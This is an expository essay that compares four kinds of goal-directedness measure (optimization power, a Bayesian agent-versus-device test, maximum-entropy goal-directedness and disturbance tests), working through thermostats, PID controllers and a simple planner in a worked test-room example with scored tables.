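# Scoring simple controllers for goal-directedness: thermostats, PID loops and planners under four kinds of measure

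## Controllers and the question of whether they have goals

A controller is a device that reads a measurement and acts on the world to keep some quantity near a chosen value. Examples include room thermostats, cruise control in cars, and the regulators that hold temperatures and pressures steady in chemical plants. People readily describe such devices as having goals, as when they say a thermostat is "trying" to keep the room at 20 °C. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s over whether that description is literally true, merely useful, or wrong. More recently, AI researchers have proposed formal measures of how strongly a system pursues a goal.

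Simple controllers are good test cases for those measures because an engineer can write down the complete rule by which they act. If two measures give a thermostat very different scores, the difference must come from the measures or from the choices of the person applying them.

### Feedback in a heated room

The value that a controller has to hold is its setpoint. The error is the measured value minus the setpoint, so a room at 18 °C with a setpoint of 20 °C has an error of −2 degrees. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setpoint and switches a heater, which is the actuator, the part that does the physical work. The heater warms the air, and the thermostat then measures the warmer air. Engineers call this loop feedback. It is negative feedback when the action opposes the error, as it does when the thermostat turns the heater on in a cold room and off once the room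 is warm.

A heater on a timer could also hold a room at 20 °C if someone knew in advance the weather, the insulation and every time the door would open. A thermostat doesn't need this information because it turns the heater on when the room cools, whatever the cause. Control engineers call an outside influence, such as a draught, a disturbance. They call a constant disturbance, such as the steady heat loss on a freezing day, a load.

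Feedback corrects an error only after it occurs. If the sensor or the heater lags, the correction arrives late and may push the room's temperature past the setpoint. In a badly designed loop, the temperature can swing more and more widely until the result is worse than having no control.

### How each controller chooses its action

The crudest design is the relay controller, also called on/off or bang-bang. It acts at full power in one direction when the error is negative and in the other when the error is positive. A household thermostat wired only to a boiler switches it off instead of acting in the second direction. An error of a hundredth of a degree brings the same response as an error of ten degrees, so the temperature typically oscillates around the setpoint. Manufacturers usually leave a small gap between the switch-on and switch-off temperatures so that sensor noise does not make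 the relay switch rapidly on and off. A good thermostat also cuts the heat slightly early, because the heating system keeps giving out warmth for a while afterwards.

A proportional controller counteracts the error with an action equal to the error multiplied by a fixed number, the gain. This removes the overreaction but leaves a steady error. If a room loses 50 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outdoors, holding it at 20 °C takes 1,000 watts when the outdoor temperature is 0 °C. A proportional controller set to 20 °C with a gain of 200 watts per degree supplies nothing at that temperature, because the error is zero. The room therefore cools until the heater's output equals the heat loss, which happens at 16 °C, where both are 800 watts. A gain of 950 watts per degree raises the resting temperature to 19 °C, but no finite gain eliminates the error, and a high gain in a room with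 delays brings back the oscillation.

The PI controller closes the gap by adding a second term, which responds to the accumulated error (the I stands for integral). As long as the room stays too cold the accumulated error keeps building and the heater's output keeps rising. The system can come to rest only at zero error, because any lasting error would go on changing the output. In the example, the accumulated term ends up supplying the whole 1,000 watts by itself. A PID controller adds a third term for the error's rate of change, its derivative. The full formula for the action u at time t is

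u(t) = −[ Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(τ) dτ + Kd · de(t)/dt ]

where e is the error, the integral runs from the start up to time t, and Kp, Ki and Kd are three gains that the engineer sets. (Many textbooks define the error the other way round, as setpoint minus measurement, and so have no minus sign.) The derivative term amounts to a straight-line forecast. Suppose that the room is one degree too cold but warming by half a degree per minute, and that Kd is two minutes' worth of Kp. The forecast error two minutes ahead is zero, so the proportional and derivative terms cancel and the controller eases off before the room gets there. In process industries more than 95 percent of control loops are of the PID type, though most of them leave out the derivative term, which is hard to tune.

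None of these controllers contains a description of the room. A planner does: it uses a model to predict the results of possible actions, and takes the best. The engineering form is model predictive control, which runs a loop with a receding horizon:

1. Predict. Starting from the current state, compute with the model what would follow from various sequences of actions over a fixed number of steps, the horizon.
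2. Choose. Add up a cost for each predicted future, for instance the squared error at every step, and pick the sequence with the lowest total.
3. Apply the first action of that sequence and discard the rest.
4. Measure again and repeat, with the horizon moved one step further on.

Suppose an actuator can raise the temperature by one degree, lower it by one or leave it alone at each step, and the planner looks two steps ahead, so there are nine possible plans. From an error of −2, heating twice gives predicted errors of −1 and 0, at a total cost of 1. Heating and then waiting costs 2, and waiting and then heating costs 5. The planner picks the first plan and carries out one step of it. If somebody opens a window and the next measured error is still −2, the planner plans again from there. Replanning makes this a feedback controller, since a planner that carried out its whole plan without measuring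 again would be no better than the timer.

The essay *Feedback is central to agency* classifies control systems by their use of feedback. A self-driving car with every turn hard-coded for one known route is non-adaptive, thermostats and PID controllers are adaptive, and model predictive control is a "two-level" adaptive system, because its search for a plan is a feedback process inside the larger loop. This distinction concerns the device's internal workings and can be hard to see from outside. A planner with a fixed model and a fixed cost function always gives the same answer for the same state, so an engineer could in principle work out all its answers beforehand and store them in a table.

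### How the thermostat became the borderline case

The modern argument begins with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a short essay that tried to make purpose a usable scientific idea again by tying it to feedback. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. He credits the essay with a central part in founding cybernetics, an approach to complex systems that had its heyday in the two decades after the Second World War.

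In the essay, Rosenblueth and colleagues consider only what goes into an object and what comes out, leaving aside its internal organisation. They call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards some final condition. They deny that this covers all machines. A clock is orderly and was built for a purpose, but it moves towards no final condition, and a roulette wheel is purposeless by design. A target-seeking torpedo is different because its remaining distance from the goal steers what it does next. They therefore propose using "teleological", the old word for goal-directed, to mean only "controlled by negative feedback". Within that class they separate behaviour that predicts, such as a cat running towards where a mouse will be, from behaviour that does not, such as an amoeba following the source it is reacting to.

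The essay does not mention thermostats, but a thermostat fits the definition as well as the torpedo does: it is purposeful, error-driven and, in its plain form, non-predictive. A planner is predictive, like the cat, and a PID controller arguably is too, because it makes a straight-line forecast. The scheme has no measure of degree, except that it ranks predictions by how many paths the behaver must foresee. Rosenblueth and Wiener also conceded that the definition of purposeful behaviour was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", since it depends so much on what an observer may interpret.

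The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that a thing is an intentional system, one with beliefs and desires, only relative to the strategy of an observer who wants to predict or explain what it does. In *True Believers* (1981), he described three such strategies. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts what an object will do from its make-up and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the design stance assumes that the object will do what it was designed to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This last strategy works on people nearly all the time, and it also works on a thermostat, which will turn off the boiler once it "believes" that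 the room is warm enough.

For Dennett, the intentional stance is worth adopting only where it gives predictive power that was not available without it. This is his answer to an objection he raised himself, that the stance works on everything. His example was the lectern in the lecture room. If we credit it with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. But everybody knew that already, and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit. Observers are free to adopt the stance or not, but Dennett holds that how well it then predicts is a matter of objective fact.

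The thermostat is hard to classify by this standard. Unlike a lectern, it varies its behaviour, and its goal predicts the variation. But an engineer who understands the switch can predict it just as well without mentioning goals, and Dennett called the thermostat about as degenerate an intentional system as could hold anyone's attention. The same mechanism, with a different sensor and actuator, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little in it is specific to temperature. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explains the difficulty by comparing the lengths of two descriptions. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" describes a reactive device, and "keep the temperature close to the setting" describes an agent. The two are about equally simple, which leaves the thermostat on a "knife edge". A falling stone is easier to describe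 physically, since a wish to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola. A neural network that plays the board game Go is easier to describe by its goal of winning, because its mechanism is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

Researchers still disagree about whether simple controllers are agents. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, cite authors who count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, and others who hold that they only behave as if they were. McGregor and colleagues recommend studying the as-if behaviour either way. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a minimum for agenthood that the thermostat fails, because it compares a temperature with a setpoint without appraising what the situation signifies. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*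 (2026) appeals to the intuition that a thermostat "merely reacts", and concludes that behaviour alone is inadequate for judging agency. All sides agree on how a thermostat works but differ over what to require of an agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that some such choice is unavoidable. To say whether a thermostat has agency, one must first decide where its boundary runs, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in its output count as adapting. Their argument is purely philosophical, not a formal proof, but the thermostat supports it at least on boundaries, since one can sensibly treat the heater as part of the system or as outside it.

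### From a verdict to a measurement

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a commentary on Dennett written with AI safety in mind, recommends that people debate how much sense it makes to consider a system an agent, instead of whether it is one. That requires a scale, and the proposed scales share some vocabulary.

A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action given an observation or a history of observations. "Heat whenever the room is below 20 °C, otherwise cool" is a policy, and so is "below 20 °C, heat nine times out of ten". A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how well it serves the supposed goal. If utility is minus the squared error in degrees, a room at the setpoint scores 0 and a room two degrees off scores −4. Bits and nats measure how improbable a result is, using base-2 and natural logarithms respectively. Getting three heads in three tosses of a fair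 coin has a probability of one in eight, which is 3 bits or about 2.08 nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

The four kinds of measure assess different things. Optimization power measures how unlikely it is that the room would have done as well without a controller. The Bayesian test of Orseau and colleagues compares how well an input-output rule and a pursued goal predict the same behaviour. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), proposed in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), measures how much better than chance one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function. The lectern problem returns here, because an analyst can always invent a utility function that fits a system's behaviour, and the paper notes that any measure of goal-directedness needs a way to exclude such inventions. Disturbance tests measure how much the controller can withstand, for instance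 how cold the day must be, or how long a window must stay open, before the temperature drifts away from the setpoint and stays away.

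## Setting up the comparison: one room and several controllers

To apply any of the four measures, an analyst has to describe the thermostat, its surroundings and its supposed goal. Two analysts who describe the same thermostat differently may get different scores from the same measure, so a fair comparison of the measures has to use the same description for all of them.

No published work appears to apply all four kinds of measure to one set of controllers, so the scores for the room below are new calculations from the published definitions. The example is small enough that a reader can check the figures by hand.

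### The test room

The room's starting error x, its temperature minus the setpoint, is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 degrees, each with a chance of one in five. A heater-cooler then changes the temperature by u degrees, where u is a whole number from −2 (full cooling) to 2 (full heating). The resulting error is x + u, and the supposed goal is to make its square small.

Five controllers act in this room. One is a heater that stays off, and another picks one of the five actions at random. The relay cools at full power if x is above 0 and otherwise heats at full power. The half-gain proportional controller halves the error, rounds the result toward zero and applies it with the opposite sign. The planner tries all five actions in a model of the room and picks the one whose predicted result has the smallest square. At x = −1, for example, the five predicted results are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1, so it heats by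 one degree. In general it picks u = −x.

Each cell of the table gives the action and then the resulting error.

| Controller | x = −2 | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater off | 0 → −2 | 0 → −1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 2 | 2 |
| Random action | any | any | any | any | any | 4 |
| Relay | 2 → 0 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 2 | −2 → −1 | −2 → 0 | 1.2 |
| Half-gain proportional | 1 → −1 | 0 → −1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | −1 → 1 | 0.8 |
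| Planner | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | −1 → 0 | −2 → 0 | 0 |

Random action does worse than no action because it adds to the scatter in the room's starting temperature. The relay loses most of its points when the room is already at the setpoint, because it has no "off" position and heats the room anyway. The half-gain controller never makes an error worse, but because of rounding it does nothing when the error is one degree.

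### The continuing version

A PI controller has no proper place in that table, because after one reading the accumulated error is just the error. The integral term would only make the response stronger, as a higher gain would. To show what accumulation does, the room has to run on:

next error = x + u + w

Here w is the disturbance or load. At each step the controller reads x and acts, and then w takes effect. Errors can now exceed two degrees, but actions are limited to 2, so a controller whose rule gives a larger value applies 2. The planner's model does not include w.

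The PI controller for this room adds the accumulated error (including the latest reading) to the present error, halves the sum, rounds toward zero and acts with the opposite sign. Suppose the room starts at the setpoint on a cold day with a load of −1. Under the half-gain controller, the error falls to −2 and stays there, because one degree of heating then matches the loss. Under the PI controller, the error runs 0, −1, −1, −1, 0 and then stays at 0. By then the accumulated error is −3, which is enough to keep the heater at 1 with no present error.

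This memory can also make the controller overshoot. Suppose a load of −3, which is more than the heater can match, lasts for four steps. The error reaches −6 while the accumulated error keeps growing. After the load ends, the PI controller keeps heating at full power until the room is eight degrees too warm. *PID Control*, a textbook chapter, describes several cures for this problem, which engineers call windup. One is to stop the accumulation while the actuator is at its limit. The PI controller here has no such protection.

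### Six choices to fix before scoring

| Choice | Setting in the test room |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The controller is the rule that turns readings into actions. The heater-cooler, the air and the weather are outside it. |
| Observation | Every controller reads x exactly, and none reads w. |
| Available actions | All five power levels, for every controller |
| Goal | A small squared error after the action |
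| Time step | Long enough for an action to take full effect |
| Conditions | Five equally likely starting errors, and no disturbance unless stated |

It is easy to overlook that the analyst chooses the system's boundaries, because the hardware seems to settle them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) draws one line around the thermostat and another around the room it is meant to influence, with the weather outside both. An analyst could also draw the first line more widely to include the people who built the thermostat. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, an installed thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, so by this definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently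 if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. The planner in the test room is not an agent either as long as its model is fixed. If heating and cooling were exchanged, it would double every error, giving a mean squared error of 8.

Moving the boundary between agent and environment can change a calculated result even when the behaviour stays the same. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, gives a minimal example from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. A program meets two equally common situations, with rewards of 1 and 0. It cannot tell them apart, so it predicts 0.5 for both. If the analyst treats this blurring as part of the world, the prediction is exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If the analyst treats the blurring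 as part of the same program, the prediction is off by 0.5 every time, and the theorem guarantees only −0.5.

How close the relay comes to the lowest possible error depends on what it can observe. Its rule uses only whether x is above 0, and its error is 1.2. If it has a full thermometer, it ignores most of the reading, and another rule could bring the error to 0 every time. If it has only a contact that closes above the setpoint, the lowest possible error is 0.6, reached by cooling one degree when the contact is closed and heating one degree otherwise.

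The relay looks better still if the analyst counts only full heating and full cooling as available actions. No rule restricted to those two actions can achieve a mean squared error below 1.2, so the relay becomes optimal, while the error for random action rises from 4 to 6. The number of available actions also limits some scores directly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that its score for a single decision can't exceed the logarithm of that number, which is 1.61 nats for five power levels and 0.69 for two. If an analyst gave the planner five levels and the relay two, their scores would have different upper limits.

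A goal such as "keep the room at 20 °C" leaves open how close is close enough. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) expresses goals as a "good set" of states, for instance those in which a thermostat's room is between 19 and 25 °C. In the test room the width of that set changes the order of the controllers:

- If only the exact setpoint is good, the half-gain controller succeeds one time in five, which is no better than the heater that stays off. The relay succeeds two times in five.
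- If one degree either way is good, the half-gain controller always succeeds and the relay fails one time in five.
- If four degrees either way is good, every controller always succeeds, including random action.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, call this the problem of granularity. Their example is the difference between wanting to win a tennis match and wanting to win it by a certain margin. They also describe a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves, so random movement can't be told apart from the pursuit of black holes. The four-degree goal has the same defect. Abel and colleagues point out the extreme case, where a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Squared error avoids these ties because it distinguishes every size of error, but it also treats one error of two degrees as being as bad as four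 errors of one degree. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. That is a reason to write the model out in full, so that readers can see what is being fitted to the system.

De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, note that physical systems keep changing between decisions, so anyone who controls one digitally must choose how finely to divide time. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) describes a thermostat whose room cools by 0.1 degrees per unit of time with the heater off and warms by 0.5 with it on. If the thermostat switches at 19 and 21 degrees, a full cycle takes 24 units, 20 of them off and 4 on. An analyst who takes a reading every 24 units will get the same temperature each time. One who takes ten readings per unit will count 240 decisions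 in the cycle, only two of which switch the heater. The ceiling in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* adds up over decisions, so it is ten times as high for the second analyst as it would be with one reading per unit.

*Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) shows that very short steps cause another difficulty, because the value of taking a particular action approaches the value of the situation itself as the step shrinks. A millisecond of heating makes almost no difference to a room, so no single action looks much better than another. Step length also affects the controller's own settings. In the computer version of PID control in Åström and Murray's *Feedback Systems* (2020), each pass through the loop adds the error times the integral gain times the step length to the accumulated term. Halving the step without updating the product of gain and step length makes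 the integral action twice as fast.

The conditions of the trial matter at least as much as the goal. If the room never started at the setpoint, the relay's mean squared error would fall to 0.5 and the half-gain controller's would rise to 1, reversing their order. If the room always started at the setpoint, the heater that stays off would be perfect. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It is ideal for reducing the flow in that pipe, but would not be in a wider one. Small differences between controllers can also change the conditions they go on to meet. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* warns that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if they act differently at the start and so end up in different situations.

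### What so small a room leaves out

In the test room an action takes full effect at once and then stops, and the sensor is never wrong. These simplifications favour the planner's rule, u = −x, and make the derivative term of a PID controller almost useless.

Inertia is the most important omission. A radiator stays hot after the boiler switches off, so what the room does next depends on the radiator's temperature as well as the air's. *PID Control* says that PI control is enough when a process behaves as if it had a single store of energy, and that the derivative term becomes useful when there are two, especially if one responds much faster than the other. It gives temperature control as the typical case. Inertia also means that a high gain can make the temperature swing. Åström and Murray simulate a proportional controller on a process with three lags in a row and change the setpoint. With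 gains of 1, 2 and 5, the remaining error is 50, 33 and 17 percent of the change, but the swings get larger, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable.

Suppose that each action in the test room takes effect one step late and that the room starts two degrees too warm. The rule u = −x applies full cooling, then applies it again because the reading has not changed yet. The error repeats the sequence 2, 2, 0, −2, −2, 0 indefinitely. Under the half-gain controller it runs 2, 2, 1, 0 and stays there. A planner with the delay in its model would allow for the cooling already on its way and reach 0 after two steps. A derivative term would help less here than with inertia. According to Åström and Murray, it has little effect where delay dominates, though it can improve control a great deal where lag dominates.

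Sensor noise increases the error of every controller that uses the reading. If each reading is equally likely to be one degree too high or one degree too low, the planner's mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.8 and the half-gain controller's from 0.8 to 1.2. The relay's error rises from 1.2 to 2, so it does no better than the heater that stays off.

Noise causes problems in a PID loop mainly through the derivative term. *PID Control* shows this for a slow signal with a fast ripple on top. If the ripple has a hundredth of the signal's amplitude and a hundred times its frequency, its derivative is as large as the signal's. Engineers therefore filter the derivative, and Åström and Murray list amplified noise among the reasons most loops omit the derivative term.

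## Optimization power: how unlikely the result would be without the controller

If a room ends exactly at its setpoint, optimization power measures how unlikely that would have been without the controller. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, defined it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

The definition requires a ranking of outcomes and a way to measure what share of the outcome space is at least as good as the outcome achieved. For a finite list, Yudkowsky measures this by counting. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share. With eight outcomes, the best scores 3 bits, the second best 2 bits and the fourth best 1 bit. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) explains bits as percentiles, with an outcome at the 50th percentile scoring 1 bit and one at the 75th scoring 2.

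Plain counting makes the score depend on how many bad outcomes the analyst lists. The final error in the test room can be any whole number from −4 to 4, so the planner, which always reaches 0, hits one outcome in nine and earns 3.17 bits. If the analyst lists errors up to ten degrees either way, the planner hits one outcome in 21 and earns 4.39 bits for the same behaviour. Yudkowsky also described the score as the improbability of the result "in the absence of optimization", which suggests using probabilities instead. Matt MacDermott and a co-author write it that way in *Optimisation Measures* (2023), with a default distribution, meaning the probabilities of outcomes assumed for the case where no controller is at work:

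optimization power of x = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least as good as x)

To score a controller with this formula, an analyst goes through five steps:

1. Put the outcomes in order, allowing ties.
2. Choose a default distribution.
3. For each outcome, add up the default probabilities of that outcome and of all others that are as good or better.
4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of each sum.
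5. Average the results over the outcomes that the controller produces.

### The scores in the test room

The default is random action. Five starting errors and five actions give 25 equally likely combinations. Outcomes closer to the setpoint are better, whether they are above or below it.

| Size of final error | Combinations at least as good | Optimization power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 25 | 2.32 |
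| 1 | 13 of 25 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 19 of 25 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 23 of 25 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 25 of 25 | 0 |

The planner scores 2.32 bits because its final error is always 0. The relay ends with an error of 0 twice, 1 degree twice and 2 degrees once, and its score averages 1.39 bits. The half-gain controller ends with an error of 0 once and 1 degree four times, and its score averages 1.22 bits. Leaving the heater off scores 1.00 bits, and acting at random scores 0.88 bits.

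The relay scores higher than the half-gain controller despite its larger mean squared error (1.2 versus 0.8). A perfect result scores about two and a half times as much as a one-degree error, and the relay has two perfect results while the half-gain controller has one.

It may seem odd that random action earns anything when it is itself the default. But the default probability of doing at least as well can't exceed 1, so no outcome has a negative score, and bad luck never cancels good luck. As *Optimisation Measures* points out, the average is zero only if the worst outcome is certain. With outcomes so finely divided that ties never happen, the default would always average one nat against itself, or 1.44 bits. Ties bring this down to 0.88 in the test room. An analyst who wants random action to score zero can subtract 0.88 from every score without changing the order. (*Fragility of Value under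 Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses the similar phrase "optimizing power" for something else, the strength with which an optimizer tilts an initial distribution towards better outcomes. There, zero does mean no change.)

### What counts as having no controller

*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) suggests getting the default from a reference agent, which could be one that does nothing. In the test room, that agent is a heater that stays off. The default probability is then 1/5 for a final error of 0, 3/5 for an error of at most one degree, and 1 for an error of at most two degrees.

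Another possibility is to keep random action as the default but to compare each result only with what random action would have done from the same starting error. A controller then gets no credit for an easy start. All three versions are reasonable, and they give these scores in bits:

| Controller | Default: random action | Default: heater off | Default: random action from the same start |
|---|---|---|---|
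| Planner | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Relay | 1.39 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Half-gain proportional | 1.22 | 1.05 | 1.29 |
| Heater off | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.05 |
| Random action | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The relay and the half-gain controller swap ranks in the last column. When the room starts at the setpoint, the relay heats it by two degrees, which is as bad as any available action, so it scores zero for that start. The half-gain controller does better because it halves the large errors, and from a start of −2 only two of the five actions do at least that well.

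The planner's score is infinite if the default is a heater that stays off from the same start. A room that starts at −2 with the heater off is certain to stay at −2, so the default probability of reaching the setpoint is zero. For the measure to work, the default has to leave some uncertainty about what would have happened.

The score also depends on the room, because it measures how much difference the controller makes there. Suppose a different room drifts back to the setpoint unaided 95 times in 100. With "heater off" as the default, a thermostat that gets it there every time scores only 0.07 bits. If the room always returned by itself, the thermostat would score zero. If the room returned by itself only one time in a thousand, a thermostat with the same perfect record would score almost 10 bits.

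Altair illustrates the choice of default with a planet hidden by fog. Probes land all over it, then roll downhill and collect at the bottom of craters. This surprises an observer who expected them to stay near where they landed, but not one who knows about the craters. Altair concludes that the more an analyst assumes about a system, the less surprising its successes will be. This is true of knowledge about whatever produces the success, but knowing how the room behaves without the controller can make success more surprising, as the infinite score shows.

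*Meaning and Agency*, an essay quoted in a comment on *Optimisation Measures*, describes a related difficulty, which is that we must already know which part of the world is the agent before we can measure its optimization power. It uses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. To measure the friend's optimization power, he has to imagine someone turning at random at each junction, which means setting aside what he believes about the friend's competence while keeping all his other beliefs. Identifying the agent is easy for a thermostat, because it has a switch, but would be much harder for a system whose controller is spread through its parts.

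A high score doesn't show that anything inside the system is controlling the outcome. Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018) gives the example of a bottle cap, which scores highly on this measure because without it the water could go almost anywhere. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) avoids the problem by defining an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possibilities, which a bottle cap doesn't do. One commenter replied to Filan that the cap is only "downstream from an optimizer", namely the people who designed it. Another objected that a person's liver would then be downstream from an optimizer of that person's income. The research group Dovetail, in *Defining optimization*, accepts that even a simple system that settles into one state is an optimizer, though not an interesting one. By that standard, a room that returns to the setpoint by itself is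 the optimizer, and its thermostat contributes little. Alex Flint's alternative in *The ground of optimization* (2020) is to check whether a system still reaches its target when something disturbs it on the way.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the problem with defaults is worse for controllers than for other optimizers. A search algorithm constructs a candidate, evaluates it and tries another. The algorithm specifies both the possibilities and the standard for judging them, so an observer can compare its final choice with a random one. Demski calls this selection and considers its optimization power fairly objective.

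A heat-seeking missile is an example of what Demski calls control. It flies one path and can't go back to try another. To say that it hit a small target, an observer has to supply the other paths it might have taken and decide how likely each would have been without guidance. The observer may also have to supply the goal, because a controller need not contain an explicit description of one. Demski calls the result "very subjective".

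Demski distinguishes selection power, which concerns what a system achieves within its model, from control power, which concerns what it achieves in the world. The planner in the test room can be scored on both, because it selects one of five predicted results and then controls an actual room. It always selects the best of the five, which is worth 2.32 bits. If heating and cooling are swapped, as in the earlier example, it still selects the best prediction, so its selection score doesn't change. But it now doubles every error in the real room, and with random action as the default, its control score falls to 0.62 bits, which is lower than the score of random action.

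Demski doesn't claim to have a sharp definition of the difference between selection and control. He considers whether controllers are systems with poor feedback, or systems whose choices affect their later options, and finds exceptions to both. He suggests selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system. He thinks somebody could invent a measure of "control power" that would be low for bottle caps and high for thermostats, but he doesn't propose one.

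His argument is right about the choice of baseline, though "very subjective" is too strong for a thermostat. An engineer can turn the thermostat off for a hundred nights and record the temperatures, or connect the heater to a random number generator and do the same. Each experiment gives a default distribution that other people can check, but the engineer can't determine by experiment which baseline to prefer.

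### Scores that grow with running time

If the test room starts afresh 100 times, random action has a (1/5)^100 chance of matching the planner every time, so the planner scores about 232 bits for the whole series. The relay scores 139 bits and random action 88. A random heater that runs for 100 steps therefore scores more than a perfect planner that runs for 37. To compare controllers fairly, an analyst needs to give them equal running times or report bits per step. Dovetail's *Optimization* calls the total "bits of optimization" and reserves "optimization power" for the rate per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics.

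Yudkowsky noticed the same ambiguity in the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers may see it as one achievement, no matter how many games it plays, but the program has to search for good moves in every game.

Adding up bits also assumes that the steps are independent, which they rarely are in a heated room. Suppose the test room runs for 100 steps with no disturbance. The planner brings the error to 0 at the first step and keeps it there. With random action as the default, matching this result takes a lucky action at every step, so the score is again 232 bits. With "heater off" as the default, the room stays at its starting temperature. It has a one in five chance of starting at the setpoint, in which case all 100 steps are perfect, so the planner scores 2.32 bits for the entire run. The planner's score for a single step was the same under both defaults, but over 100 steps it is 100 times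 higher under random action than under "heater off".

*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* adds that a preference order over outcomes doesn't determine how to judge a whole run. An order is enough to judge a run by its last, worst or median step, but averaging the steps requires assigning numbers to the outcomes. Each step's bits can serve as those numbers, but the essay points out that the analyst is then adding up rewards, as in reinforcement learning, and loses the advantage of needing only an order.

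### Effort and the size of an improvement

The score doesn't depend on how a system found its result. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) compared two tasks. One is to find the number that must be added to x to give z, which takes a single subtraction. The other is to find values that make a complicated logical formula true, which is notoriously hard for computers. Both tasks can be set up so that a random guess has the same chance of success. A pocket calculator then scores as many bits for the subtraction as a powerful solver does for the formula.

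Yudkowsky had answered a similar point in the discussion of his original essay. He said that he was measuring the size of the target, and that effort is a separate matter because a problem that is trivial for one mind may be too hard for another. Measuring how impressive a solution is, he said, would require a more complicated measure. This is a fair reply, but it means that a thermostat that happens to suit its room gets the same score as one that computed what to do.

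Another objection was that a program could get the highest score by trying every possibility, which takes no intelligence. The answer in the 2012 discussion was that the score applies to the whole system, including its hardware and the time available. If the search would take a century and the program has only a year, it achieves nothing and so scores zero.

The score also doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. The 2012 essay describes an AI that nobody need fear because its solution, though ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one, is only slightly better. In temperature control, if the default temperatures are spread evenly around the setpoint, halving the error from two degrees to one earns one bit. Halving it from two thousandths of a degree to one thousandth also earns one bit, though nobody in the room would notice the difference.

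Some commenters replied that this is a fact about the problem and not a fault in the measure. If half of all solutions are already worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, then one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The reply works when the outcome is certain, because a better outcome never gets a lower score. It fails once the analyst averages scores over several possible outcomes. *Optimisation Measures* gives an example with three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that always produces the middle outcome has an average value of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that produces the best and the worst equally often has an average value of 2 but scores 0.79 bits. The relay overtakes the half-gain controller in the same way.

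### Repairs that use utilities

The obvious fix is to score outcomes with a utility function instead of only ranking them. But the usual theory of utility doesn't set a zero point or a unit. Adding 100 to every utility, or doubling them all, leaves the preferences unchanged, so it shouldn't change the score.

*Optimisation Measures* discusses a version that measures every utility from the worst possible outcome. It scores a result by the share of the default's expected utility, rather than of the default probability, that comes from outcomes at least as good. With minus the squared error as the utility, the planner scores 1.91 bits, the relay 1.03 and the half-gain controller 0.85, so the order of the last two is still wrong. The score also depends on outcomes that never happen. Adding an impossible error of ten degrees raises the planner's score to 2.26 bits. Under the post's formula, the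 score approaches Yudkowsky's original one as the impossible outcome gets worse, although the post says that a bad enough impossible outcome can make the score as low as one likes.

The post adapts an earlier suggestion by Altair, dividing the gain in expected utility by the absolute value of the default's expected utility. The planner then scores 1, the half-gain controller 0.8 and the relay 0.7. This ranking matches their ranking by mean squared error, but adding 100 to all the utilities reduces the planner's score to 0.04.

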